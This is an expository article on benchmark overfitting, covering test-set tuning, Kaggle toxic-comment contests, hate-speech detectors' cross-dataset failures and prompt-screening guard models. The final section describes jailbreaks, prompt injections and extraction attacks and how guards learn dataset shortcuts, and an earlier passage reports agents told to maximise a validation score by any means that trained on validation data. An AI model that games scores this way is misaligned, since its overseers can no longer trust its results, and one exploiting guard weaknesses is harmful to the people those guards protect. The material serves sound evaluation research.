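Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created. They count the bits of information that the expert would need, along with the training data, to build a model as accurate as the one being evaluated. The count excludes what the expert already knew, because it can't depend on the test set, but includes later discoveries, which may have become popular because they did well on that test.

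For the image classifier ResNet-152, they get 426 bits. The network's top-5 error on ImageNet (how often the right answer is missing from its five best guesses) was 4.49%, and their theorem puts the true figure below 7.39% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the sleeper already knew an earlier network, AlexNet, whose designers may have developed it without using this test set. Without that assumption the limit is 8.49%, and with a less compact way of encoding English it is 9.49%. The argument rules out severe overfitting on ImageNet, but it can't show that the inflation is below one point. With 1,000 test images instead of 50,000, the same formula would only put the error below about 43%.

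Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea on AI agents that do machine-learning research. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start afresh with no memory of earlier scores. The experiment had three steps:

1. One agent trained model after model, seeing how each scored on a validation set that it reused throughout.
2. A second agent summarised the strategy behind each record-breaking model in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
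3. A third agent received only the summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model.

For 38 of the 41 records, the third agent's result was at most 5% worse than the first agent's. Without a summary, the third agent only matched the first agent's earliest model. In a separate experiment, the first agent saw only whether each model had beaten the previous best, and it did at least as well on all eight tasks as when it saw full scores. One of the tasks was classifying text as positive or negative.

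Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the method fail by giving the first agent direct access to the validation examples and telling it to maximise its score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the agent's validation score was more than 10% better than its score on examples it had never seen. Summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation score in all 38 cases, and failed in only 6 of the other 64.

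The results fit the explanation well, but the formal guarantee is weak and covers only the third agent's model. If the agents choose from 100,000 possible tokens, a 32-token summary gives a margin of about 10 points on 20,000 examples. The classification tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples, so the results do not show that agents are equally safe with a few hundred examples. In the deliberate failures, the agents often trained on the validation examples, which is leakage, a much cruder problem than reacting to scores.

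### Tuning directly on the test set

Under the textbook rule, developers must not use the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of passes through the data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures what happens when developers break this rule.

In each run, they trained one type of model with 30 random combinations of settings. They then compared the test scores of the combination that did best on a validation set and the one that did best on the test set. The difference, which can't be negative, is the gain from tuning on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight model types on five tasks, training 36,000 models in total.

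| Task | Test examples | Average gain, by model type | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | about 509 | 1.3–2.8 points | 26% |
| Simplified digit signals (MNIST-1D) | about 736 | 0.7–1.6 points | 41% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | about 750 | 1.0–1.6 points | 13% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | about 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 points | 20% |
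| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | about 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 points | 48% |

The gain from tuning on the test set was statistically significant for every model type on every task, but it was tiny on the largest test set. In most of the runs with no gain, the same settings scored best on both the validation and test sets. Where there was a gain, it appears to have come from luck with the particular test examples. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht and colleagues, those tuned on the test set scored 86.12% and those tuned on the validation set scored 86.16%.

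Tuning every model on the test set hardly affected the ranking. Two neighbouring models swapped places on MRPC and two on CoLA, and the winner was the same on all five tasks. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a reason to tolerate the practice as long as researchers report it.

That conclusion holds only if all competitors tune in the same way. On MRPC, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both were tuned on the validation set. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.1% and appeared to win. A buyer who compares published scores usually can't check how each developer tuned its model.

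The gains could also be larger in ordinary development. Random search ignores earlier scores when it picks new settings, whereas people and adaptive search programs use them. Fregonara and colleagues also measured single searches, while many teams may reuse a popular test set for years.

### Two competitions on toxic comments

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, has run several Kaggle competitions on toxic comments. In the first, the public scores predicted the private ones well, but in the fourth the public ranking was almost useless for predicting the private one.

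In the 2018 competition, participants estimated the probability that a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages deserved each of six labels, including threat, insult and identity hate. Entries were scored by their average AUC over the six labels. The best public score was 0.9890 and the best private score was 0.9885, according to *toxic comments classification*, a participant's code page. That participant's score fell from 0.9817 (public) to 0.9801 (private). These scores show no sign of substantial overfitting, but the two best may come from different teams, so the difference between them does not measure how much any one model overfitted.

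Another participant, in the forum thread *Kaggle NLP Competition*, reported scores of 0.9876 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.9842 on the public leaderboard. Tuning on the public score would have raised the leaderboard figure, so the gap must have another cause. The training and test comments may have differed slightly, or the participant may have overfitted to the cross-validation score.

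The 2021–22 competition returned to Wikipedia comments, but models had to rank them by severity. Each rater saw two comments and chose the more toxic one, which Jigsaw's overview, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, describes as much easier than judging a comment alone. A model gave every comment a number, and its score was the share of pairs in which the rater's choice had the higher number. Raters sometimes disagreed about the same pair, so no model could reach 100%.

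*Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments 14th Place Solution* suggests that the competition's small public test set led many teams to overfit. It reports that only 5% of the 200,000 test pairs, about 10,000, counted towards the public score. It also says that participants received a validation set but no training data, and had to assemble their own from earlier competitions and other collections.

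*[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022), by a participant who finished 40th out of 2,302, reports that most of the top 50 teams rose by more than 1,000 places when the private scores came out. If the public ranking had been random, a team that finished 25th would have had about a 55% chance of rising that far. The public ranking was therefore about as useful as random selection for finding the best models, or worse.

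Both participants relied mainly on the validation set. The 14th-place participant ignored the public score and used cross-validation, making sure no comment appeared in both the training and validation parts. Their entry with the highest cross-validation score also had their highest private score. The 40th-place participant gave the validation score a weight of 0.75 and the public score a weight of 0.25.

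Large changes in rank don't prove that teams overfitted. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many teams have almost the same score, small random differences can move them hundreds of places. At 70% agreement, a score on 10,000 independent pairs has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The actual standard deviation is probably higher, since comments recurred across pairs.

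Chance doesn't easily explain what the participant who came 40th found, though. Simple models based on word frequencies did well on the public score and badly in validation, while large language models did the opposite. Teams may have tuned the simple models to the public pairs, or the public pairs may have differed from the validation set. Neither written account explains how Jigsaw chose the public 5% or compares public and private scores, so it isn't clear how many points overfitting added. The public score was still somewhat informative, since adding one of the simple models slightly improved this participant's private result.

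### When safety classifiers are more exposed

Safety test sets can be much smaller than they look, because harmful texts are often rare. Suppose a developer tests 30 filters on 10,000 messages, only 100 of them threats, and each filter truly catches 90% of threats. If their errors are independent, the best filter will appear to catch between 95% and 96% on average. The inflation is smaller if the filters make similar mistakes, but the other 9,900 messages don't reduce it. Developers who report separate results for self-harm, threats and other categories may have even fewer examples for each.

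The examples may also come from few sources. If one persistent user wrote most of the threats in a test set, or a few patients account for most of the clinical notes about an illness, the developers can easily choose a filter that happens to suit those few people. The competitors with brain recordings from seven people were in much the same position.

Tuning is riskier when the split isn't random, because a choice that helps on one part can hurt on the other. Bönisch and Losaria describe a competition to forecast Walmart's sales in which the public and private parts covered different periods. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05 because this improved their public scores. Sales then didn't rise as expected, and some of the public top 100 fell a long way. Developers of a threat filter could make the same mistake by choosing a threshold that suits one unusual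 month.

Finally, many public test sets include their labels. Kaggle's participants saw only scores, and the agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues overfitted badly only when they could see the validation examples and were told to exploit them. Anyone who downloads a published safety test set can also see its examples, and can read through a filter's mistakes and add a rule for each one.

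## Why did near-perfect hate-speech detectors fail on other data?

In 2017 and 2018, two research groups reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% for programs that detect hate speech on Twitter. Arango, Pérez and Poblete re-ran both programs in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019, extended version 2021). Errors in the testing had added 15 to 20 points to the scores, and on another collection of tweets both programs missed nearly nine in ten hateful posts.

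Part of a detector's drop in score on other data may come from inconsistent labels rather than from the detector itself. Researchers define hate speech in different ways, so two datasets can give the same post opposite labels.

### Test posts in the training data

Badjatiya and colleagues built the first detector, and Agrawal and Awekar the second. Both groups used about 16,000 tweets, labeled racist, sexist or neither, that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Some tweets had disappeared by late 2018, but Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949, about a third of them hateful. They ran the original code and got almost the same results as the two groups had reported. Their main measure was macro-average F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label.

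Badjatiya's detector worked in two stages. First, a neural network learned a list of numbers for each word that helped predict the tweets' labels. Then decision trees classified each tweet from the average of its words' numbers. The group separated training tweets from test tweets only for the second stage, so the first stage used the labels of every test tweet. This leakage is easy to overlook because the decision trees never trained directly on a test tweet. When Arango and colleagues ran the first stage on the training tweets alone, macro F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%, and recall for sexist tweets fell from 87.5% to 47.8%.

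Agrawal and Awekar made the mistake that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, duplicating the rarer examples before splitting the data. They tripled the hateful tweets, a step known as oversampling. Suppose a collection has three hateful posts, A, B and C, and nine harmless ones. Tripling the hateful posts gives 18 posts, and a random third of them might go into the test set like this:

| | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
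|---|---|---|
| Training set | A, A, B, C, C, C | six posts |
| Test set | A, B, B | three other posts |

Every hateful post in the test set now has a copy in the training set. A program that flags a post only if it matches a training post marked hateful would score 100% on this test but would miss every new hateful post.

Oversampling produced three copies of each hateful post. Arango and colleagues calculate that if 15% of the posts go into the test set, a hateful post has a 38% chance of having copies in both the training and test sets. They treat 38% as the recall of a program that flags only posts repeated from the training set, but that is far too low, because most of the remaining 62% have no copy in the test set. If one copy is in the test set, the chance that the other two are also there is 0.15², or about 2%, so the program would catch about 98% of the hateful test posts. With the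 original code, the detector had a recall of 96% for racist tweets and 97% for sexist ones. When Arango and colleagues split the data before oversampling, recall fell to 81% and 77%, and macro F1 fell from 94.5% to 79.6%.

### Recognising authors instead of hate

The corrected scores were still misleading, because a few people wrote most of the hateful tweets. Eight users wrote all the racist tweets, and one of them wrote more than 90%. Another user wrote at least 40% of the sexist ones. Together, these two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. Without using the text at all, a rule that labeled the first user's tweets racist, the second user's sexist, and all others harmless would be correct for roughly 87% of the collection.

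The detectors used only text, but text can reveal a prolific author's habits and interests. In their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) report that "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate in this collection. A random split puts tweets by the same authors in both the training and test sets, so these words still help the detectors classify the test tweets.

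Arango and colleagues therefore split the tweets by author in three different ways, so that nobody's tweets were in both sets. They also tested the detectors on 9,000 tweets about women and immigrants from SemEval 2019, a research competition.

| Test | Badjatiya's detector, macro F1 | Agrawal and Awekar's detector, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| After correcting the leakage | 73.1% | 79.6% |
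| Authors absent from training | 43.9% | 34.9% |
| SemEval 2019 tweets | 47.5% | 47.2% |

The last two rows merge racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class, which should if anything make the task easier. The share of hateful tweets also varies between the tests, which affects F1 but not recall. On tweets by new authors, recall was only 15.4% for the first detector and 3.5% for the second. These results reflect the collection more than the two methods, because so few people had written the hateful tweets that neither detector had much chance to learn how anyone else expresses hate.

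Arango and colleagues tried to repair the collection by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from a dataset by Davidson and colleagues. After training on this mixture, the two detectors' F1 for hateful SemEval tweets rose from about 21% to 53% and 62%. However, flagging every tweet would score 59%, because 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful. The better detector flagged about three-quarters of all the tweets. Macro F1 rose only to 51.6% and 54.1%.

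The repair may also have created a new shortcut. Every tweet taken from the Davidson dataset was hateful, so a detector could learn to tell the two collections apart and flag any tweet that resembled Davidson's.

Outsiders often can't check for this kind of author bias, because most published datasets leave out user identifiers. The SemEval organisers declined to say which of their tweets shared an author, citing privacy law and their view that detection should focus on language, not users. Arango and colleagues reply that dataset builders could protect privacy and still disclose whether a large share of the messages comes from the same people.

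### Pairs of hateful and harmless sentences

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses short sentences, each written to test one ability, such as telling a hateful statement from its negation. Software engineers call this functional testing.

The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They created 29 tests, 18 of them on hateful sentences and 11 on harmless ones that resemble them. For example, "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants". They made most of the sentences by inserting one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people, into a template. Five annotators then labelled every sentence. If fewer than four gave a sentence its intended label, the researchers removed it and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 test cases.

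Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a widely used language model, one trained on the Davidson dataset and the other on a dataset by Founta and colleagues. They also tested two commercial services, SiftNinja and Perspective. Perspective comes from Jigsaw, which ran the toxic-comment competitions. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly in seven of the tests.

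| Type of sentence | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Praise for a group | harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
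| Slurs used as insults | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Swearing without hate | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective flagged nearly all the sentences that expressed hatred, but it also flagged 96% of the sentences that rejected it. The BERT models had the same weakness. All three seem to have learned to treat certain phrases and slurs as hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence. They weren't simply reacting to rude words, because they distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing.

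SiftNinja looks much better on the harmless sentences, but mainly because it flagged so little. It caught fewer than one in ten explicit statements of hatred. It flagged slurs more often, including half of the hateful ones and more than 80% of the reclaimed ones, as one would expect from a program that relies heavily on a word list.

A platform that used one of these detectors to delete posts would remove posts by people reclaiming a slur against their own group and by people quoting hate speech to challenge it.

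The usual test sets had given little sign of these problems. The BERT models' macro F1 scores on held-out tweets, 70.8% and 70.3%, showed that the models made many errors, but not where. Yin and Zubiaga explain that less than 3% of social media content is hateful or offensive, so researchers find examples by searching for slurs and other keywords or by following users already known for hate. In such a collection, a slur can be a good predictor of hate, and a random split carries the same pattern into the test set.

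The sentences that would expose a keyword rule are also likely to be rare in such a test set. If one post in 200 quotes hate speech to condemn it, a detector that misclassifies every such post loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. In HateCheck, about one case in 22 is of this kind, and each type of sentence has its own score.

An average can also hide differences between groups. The two BERT models had nearly the same held-out score, but on sentences about disabled people, the first was right 71% of the time and the second 37%. On sentences about women, the first was right 35% of the time and the second 52%. The models have the same architecture, so the difference presumably comes from their training data.

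HateCheck can't replace a test on real posts. Its templates produce many near-identical cases; the 133 negated sentences probably come from only 19 patterns, each repeated for seven groups. A good result shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness. A fixed set of sentences also won't include new slang. The results for the two commercial services date from December 2020 and January 2021, and Perspective's depend on the 50% threshold the researchers chose.

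### When datasets disagree about what hate is

Yin and Zubiaga report that BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 when researchers trained them on one of four datasets and tested them on another. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) repeats an earlier explanation by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, who trace such losses to differences in topic and definition. A detector that has learned to associate football with hate will do badly on posts about other topics. It can also lose points because the new dataset's annotators followed different rules.

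The rules for labelling hate speech vary a great deal between datasets. Waseem and Hovy told annotators to mark a tweet as hateful if it used a racial or sexist slur. Davidson and colleagues told theirs that an offensive word didn't by itself make a tweet hateful. In the SemEval data, only attacks on women or immigrants count, so an attack on disabled people carries the label "not hateful". Some datasets include insults to men or white people and others exclude them.

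One can therefore object that cross-dataset tests are unfair. If a company trains a detector to follow one policy, its output should differ from labels based on another, and a low score might only reflect differences between the two policies. This objection is clearly right in some cases. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) points out that datasets of implicit hate put explicit abuse in the negative class. If a general hate detector flags an open threat in one of these datasets, that counts as a false positive, although the detector has done what its developers wanted.

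Different definitions of hate speech can't account for either drop on the Waseem and Hovy tweets themselves, because the labels stayed the same when Arango and colleagues corrected the leakage and when they split the tweets by author.

Waseem and Hovy's labeling rules don't explain much of the failure on SemEval either. The rules are broad, covering slurs, negative stereotypes and even some criticism of minorities. A detector that followed them should flag most of SemEval's attacks on women and immigrants, and probably some harmless tweets too. Instead, the detectors missed about 87% of the hateful tweets.

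Differing definitions of hate speech also can't explain most of HateCheck's findings, since no ordinary definition treats "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful. Reclaimed slurs are the exception, because a detector could reasonably flag them under Waseem and Hovy's rule about slurs. But neither BERT model was trained on Waseem and Hovy's data, and Davidson instructed annotators to consider the context.

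Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, went further and tested detectors against their own datasets' definitions. They used six popular datasets and proceeded in three steps:

1. They broke each written definition into parts, such as which groups it protects and whether it covers stereotypes or incitement to violence.
2. They marked the same features in HateCheck's sentences, added some offensive but not hateful ones, and adjusted the correct labels to suit each definition.
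3. They trained models on each dataset, tested them on the sentences, and looked in the training data for the causes of unexpected errors.

Because HateCheck's sentences are so simple, Khurana and colleagues expected at least 80% accuracy wherever a definition was clear, but most models fell short. Those trained on the HateXplain dataset missed most of the hateful sentences. Those trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did badly on racism and sexism, the only kinds of hate the dataset was built to cover. The training data may explain why, since the word "black" occurs in only 64 of the training tweets, 11 of them labeled racist, and several of the sexist tweets contain phrases such as "I'm not sexist". A model can score well on similar tweets without learning what the definition describes.

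Only the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, which consists of synthetic posts written to be hard for classifiers, produced models that mostly followed its own definition of hate speech. These models still flagged attacks on white people, which the definition excludes. The dataset shares some authors with HateCheck, but only 0.05% of its posts match HateCheck sentences.

Khurana and colleagues also checked whether models did better at catching hateful posts from other datasets when those datasets defined hate speech similarly to their training data. They found no such tendency, though there should have been one if definitions were the main cause of cross-dataset losses. But this comparison counted only the hateful posts a model caught and ignored false alarms. The models trained on the synthetic posts, more than half of which are hateful, again performed best. When the researchers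 made hate rarer in that training set, the models did significantly worse on other datasets, so part of their success may have come from flagging more posts.

A detector may fail under its own definition of hate speech for reasons other than a learned shortcut. HateCheck's short, tidy sentences differ from most tweets, and the unfamiliar style alone could cause errors. Three of the datasets also have a separate class for offensive or abusive posts, and most results for those datasets improved when Khurana and colleagues removed that class.

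An experiment that keeps the definition the same and changes only the combination of words gives better evidence of shortcuts. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) used posts in which annotators had labelled each part separately, for example "artists" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Even with these detailed labels, models had trouble with combinations of expressions not seen in training. The researchers then created about 364,000 synthetic posts in which every expression occurs equally often in every context, so that the context no longer predicts the label. Adding these posts to the real training data improved detection of new combinations.

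### Cross-dataset scores in 2026

Newer language models transfer better than BERT, but they still lose accuracy on other datasets. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) trained many models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. It measured AUC, which doesn't improve when a model's threshold for flagging text is lowered.

The table compares BERT with Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from Google. Within each row, the test posts are the same and only the training data differs, because some test sets are easier than others. The first figure under "other training data" is for the better of the two alternatives.

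| Test set | BERT, same dataset | BERT, other training data | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.666, 0.601 | 0.913 | 0.823, 0.785 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.707, 0.663 | 0.915 | 0.844, 0.835 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.797, 0.777 | 0.950 | 0.914, 0.831 |

BERT's AUC fell by 5 to 27 points when its training data came from another dataset, and Gemma's fell by 4 to 13. Some of each drop may come from differences in how the datasets define hate speech, so these figures are an upper limit on how much shortcuts reduced AUC.

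Large models do not always generalize well, however. After training on HateXplain, Gemma had an AUC of 0.915 on that dataset's test posts, and Mistral 24B, a model of similar size, had 0.924. On HateCheck, Gemma scored 0.950 and Mistral 0.524, which is close to guessing. Anyone choosing by the HateXplain score would have picked Mistral. A single training run can go wrong for technical reasons, and one smaller model in the same experiments had an AUC of 0.149 on its own dataset, far worse than chance. But Mistral's problem was not visible in its HateXplain score.

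*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) gives a milder example. It compares fully training a large language model with training only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's output. The second method scored less than two points below the first on the dataset used for training, but up to seven points below it on others.

Girón and colleagues also tried separating the recognition of hateful content from the definition of hate. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, or quotes hateful words without endorsing them. A small decision tree then learns from the dataset's labels how to combine the answers. Developers can adapt the detector to another policy by retraining only the tree.

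With Gemma answering the questions, the method averaged 0.861 when the training and test posts came from the same dataset, compared with 0.926 for ordinary training. When they came from different datasets, the averages were 0.819 and 0.839. Ordinary training's lead therefore shrank from 6.5 points to 2. More than two-thirds of its same-dataset lead came from learning things specific to one dataset, whether its annotators' rules or its shortcuts.

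*PersonaHate* (2026) takes another recent approach, training on synthetic posts based on invented personas. Its best models have F1 scores above 70% on three of four benchmarks, even though the benchmarks label hate in different ways. The two older detectors scored 47% on SemEval, but the test sets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

A good score on several datasets may not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the common datasets all contain far more hate than a typical day on a platform. *HateDay* (2024) therefore tested publicly available detectors on a sample representing one day on Twitter, across several languages and countries. The paper describes their performance in real social media settings as "largely unknown" until then.

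## Do classifiers that screen AI prompts recognise attacks or datasets?

Guard models, which screen the prompts people send to AI systems, now average around 90% on the public prompt sets developers use to compare them. Two studies suggest that these scores depend partly on familiar data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that classifiers did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that a leading guard model classified 91% of public prompts correctly but only 34% of newly written ones. Neither study proves that the classifiers recognise datasets instead of attacks, and some of the gaps Young reports come mostly from differences in the two tests' mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

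### Guards and their test sets

A company that runs a chatbot may want a guard to stop several kinds of prompt:

- plain requests for harmful content
- jailbreaks, which use unusual wording to get round the chatbot's safety training
- prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions, often in an email or other material that the AI system will read
- extraction attempts, which aim to obtain a password or other secret from the system

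Many prompt classifiers detect only some kinds of unsafe prompt well. In Fomin's tests, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 97% of plain harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks and 15% of extraction attempts.

This kind of specialisation can look like overfitting. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench, which it treats as unseen data. It interprets the drop as evidence of memorisation. But the detector may have failed on JailbreakBench because its developers built it for a different task. Fomin found that the same detector flagged 74% of jailbreaks, every extraction attempt and none of the plain harmful requests. Despite its name, JailbreakBench's harmful examples are largely plain requests.

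Developers tend to compare guards on the same few prompt sets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives results for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on seven public English sets. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses the same seven and reports averages of 90.9 and 92.1 for two newer guards. The table shows the Qwen Team's F1 scores on four of the sets and the average over all seven.

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | HarmBench | Average of seven |
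|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 99.0 | 79.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 98.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 98.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each set | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 90.0 |

ToxicChat consists of real prompts from users of a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on it.

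The test sets also follow different policies. Qwen3Guard labels each prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial prompts as unsafe, which suits Aegis, and its loose mode treats them as safe, which suits OpenAI's set. The Qwen Team discloses that the published average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each set. A company that screens live traffic has to pick a mode without knowing the right answers. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen. Choosing the mode by test set adds nearly four points, more than any of the average gains that Fregonara and colleagues got by tuning settings on a test set.

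Outsiders can rarely check whether a guard's developers trained it on the test prompts. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards, lists most of them as trained wholly or partly on in-house data. The Qwen Team describes 1.19 million training examples for its guard, some labelled by people and others synthetic. To discourage shortcuts, it created pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording.

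### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained new classifiers and so could control their training data. The study, a workshop paper, uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets had the same purpose and format, so Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17.

The classifiers use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin took the 4,096 activations from the last layer at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then multiplied each activation by a learned weight, added the results, and converted the sum into a probability that the prompt was malicious.

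Fomin first tested the classifiers with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random, so each dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which trains a classifier on 16 of the 17 datasets, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. Other researchers had already used this method to test models on new domains.

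| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of its figures is probably slightly off.) With Llama, the classifier ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of random pairs under cross-validation and 8.8% under LODO, 22 times as often.

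Cross-validation is so easy here partly because many of the datasets contain only one class. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, and together these 11 supply 61% of the prompts. For these prompts, identifying the source dataset is enough to determine the label.

All the prompts from Enron, a collection of company emails, are harmless. All those from Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, are malicious and begin with the same instructions to the AI system. A classifier could learn to pass anything that looks like an Enron email and flag anything that begins with Mosscap's instructions. In use, it might pass an attack inside an ordinary email and flag a harmless question sent to a system with similar instructions.

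Giving every prompt the more common label in its source dataset would be right for about 90% of prompts across all the datasets combined. The source is also easy to recognise from the prompt. Fomin trained another classifier to identify each prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap. On the five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation. Half the prompts in one of them, jayavibhav, are malicious. The classifier was right on 94.5% of jayavibhav's official test prompts when its training data included other prompts from the dataset, and on 69.1% of the whole dataset when Fomin left it out of training. On SafeGuard, another of the five, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

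It was hard to predict which datasets a classifier would do poorly on. The classifier based on Llama caught 91% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It also caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent. The classifier based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them, although its AUC in cross-validation was slightly higher than the Llama version's.

There are three reasons not to treat the 8-to-16-point gap as an exact measure of reliance on datasets.

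The way LODO combines results may exaggerate the gap. Each dataset gets its scores from a different classifier, so the combined AUC often compares a malicious prompt scored by one classifier with a harmless prompt scored by another. If some classifiers generally give higher scores, the combined AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy figures for individual datasets avoid this problem, and most of them also fell.

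Leaving out a dataset can also remove most examples of one kind of attack, and a classifier may then do badly because it was trained on too few similar examples. To examine this, Fomin also left out whole categories of prompts. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71% when one of the two datasets of this kind stayed in training and 45% when neither did, so training on one helped with the other. For indirect prompt injections, which are contained in material that the AI system reads, accuracy was 62.3% with the two other datasets of this kind in training and 61.6% without them. The other two datasets therefore barely helped with the third, as one would expect if the classifier had mostly learned the peculiarities of each source.

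The third problem, duplicate prompts, has the opposite effect. Exact copies across datasets make up 10.5% of the data, and all of them are harmless. When Fomin leaves out one dataset, copies of its prompts can remain in the training data, which makes the LODO test slightly too easy. Fomin expects removing the copies would widen the gap.

### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin then tried to identify which parts of the classifier depended on particular datasets. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations, can convert them into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, with about 47 active on average for each word or piece of a word.

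The retention measure compares a feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset is missing. If w is feature j's weight after training on all the datasets, and w with the superscript (−i) is its weight without dataset i, then

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Leaving out any one dataset usually changes the weight very little, but leaving out one particular dataset reduces it to 0.06. The feature's retention for that dataset is then 0.06/2.0, or 3%. Fomin found a feature with 3% retention when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. It was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so someone comparing only those rates would have thought it a good sign of an attack.

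Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma. Llama's share would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 30% and rise to 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

Low retention is only indirect evidence of a shortcut, because a feature can lose weight for other reasons. Mosscap supplies nearly all the extraction attempts, so even a feature that recognised those attempts would lose most of its supporting examples if Mosscap were removed. A feature can also lose weight because the classifier relies on a similar one instead.

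Fomin tested seven standard remedies, six with Llama and one with Gemma. The table shows how each changed average accuracy under LODO.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Ignore the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Give smaller datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
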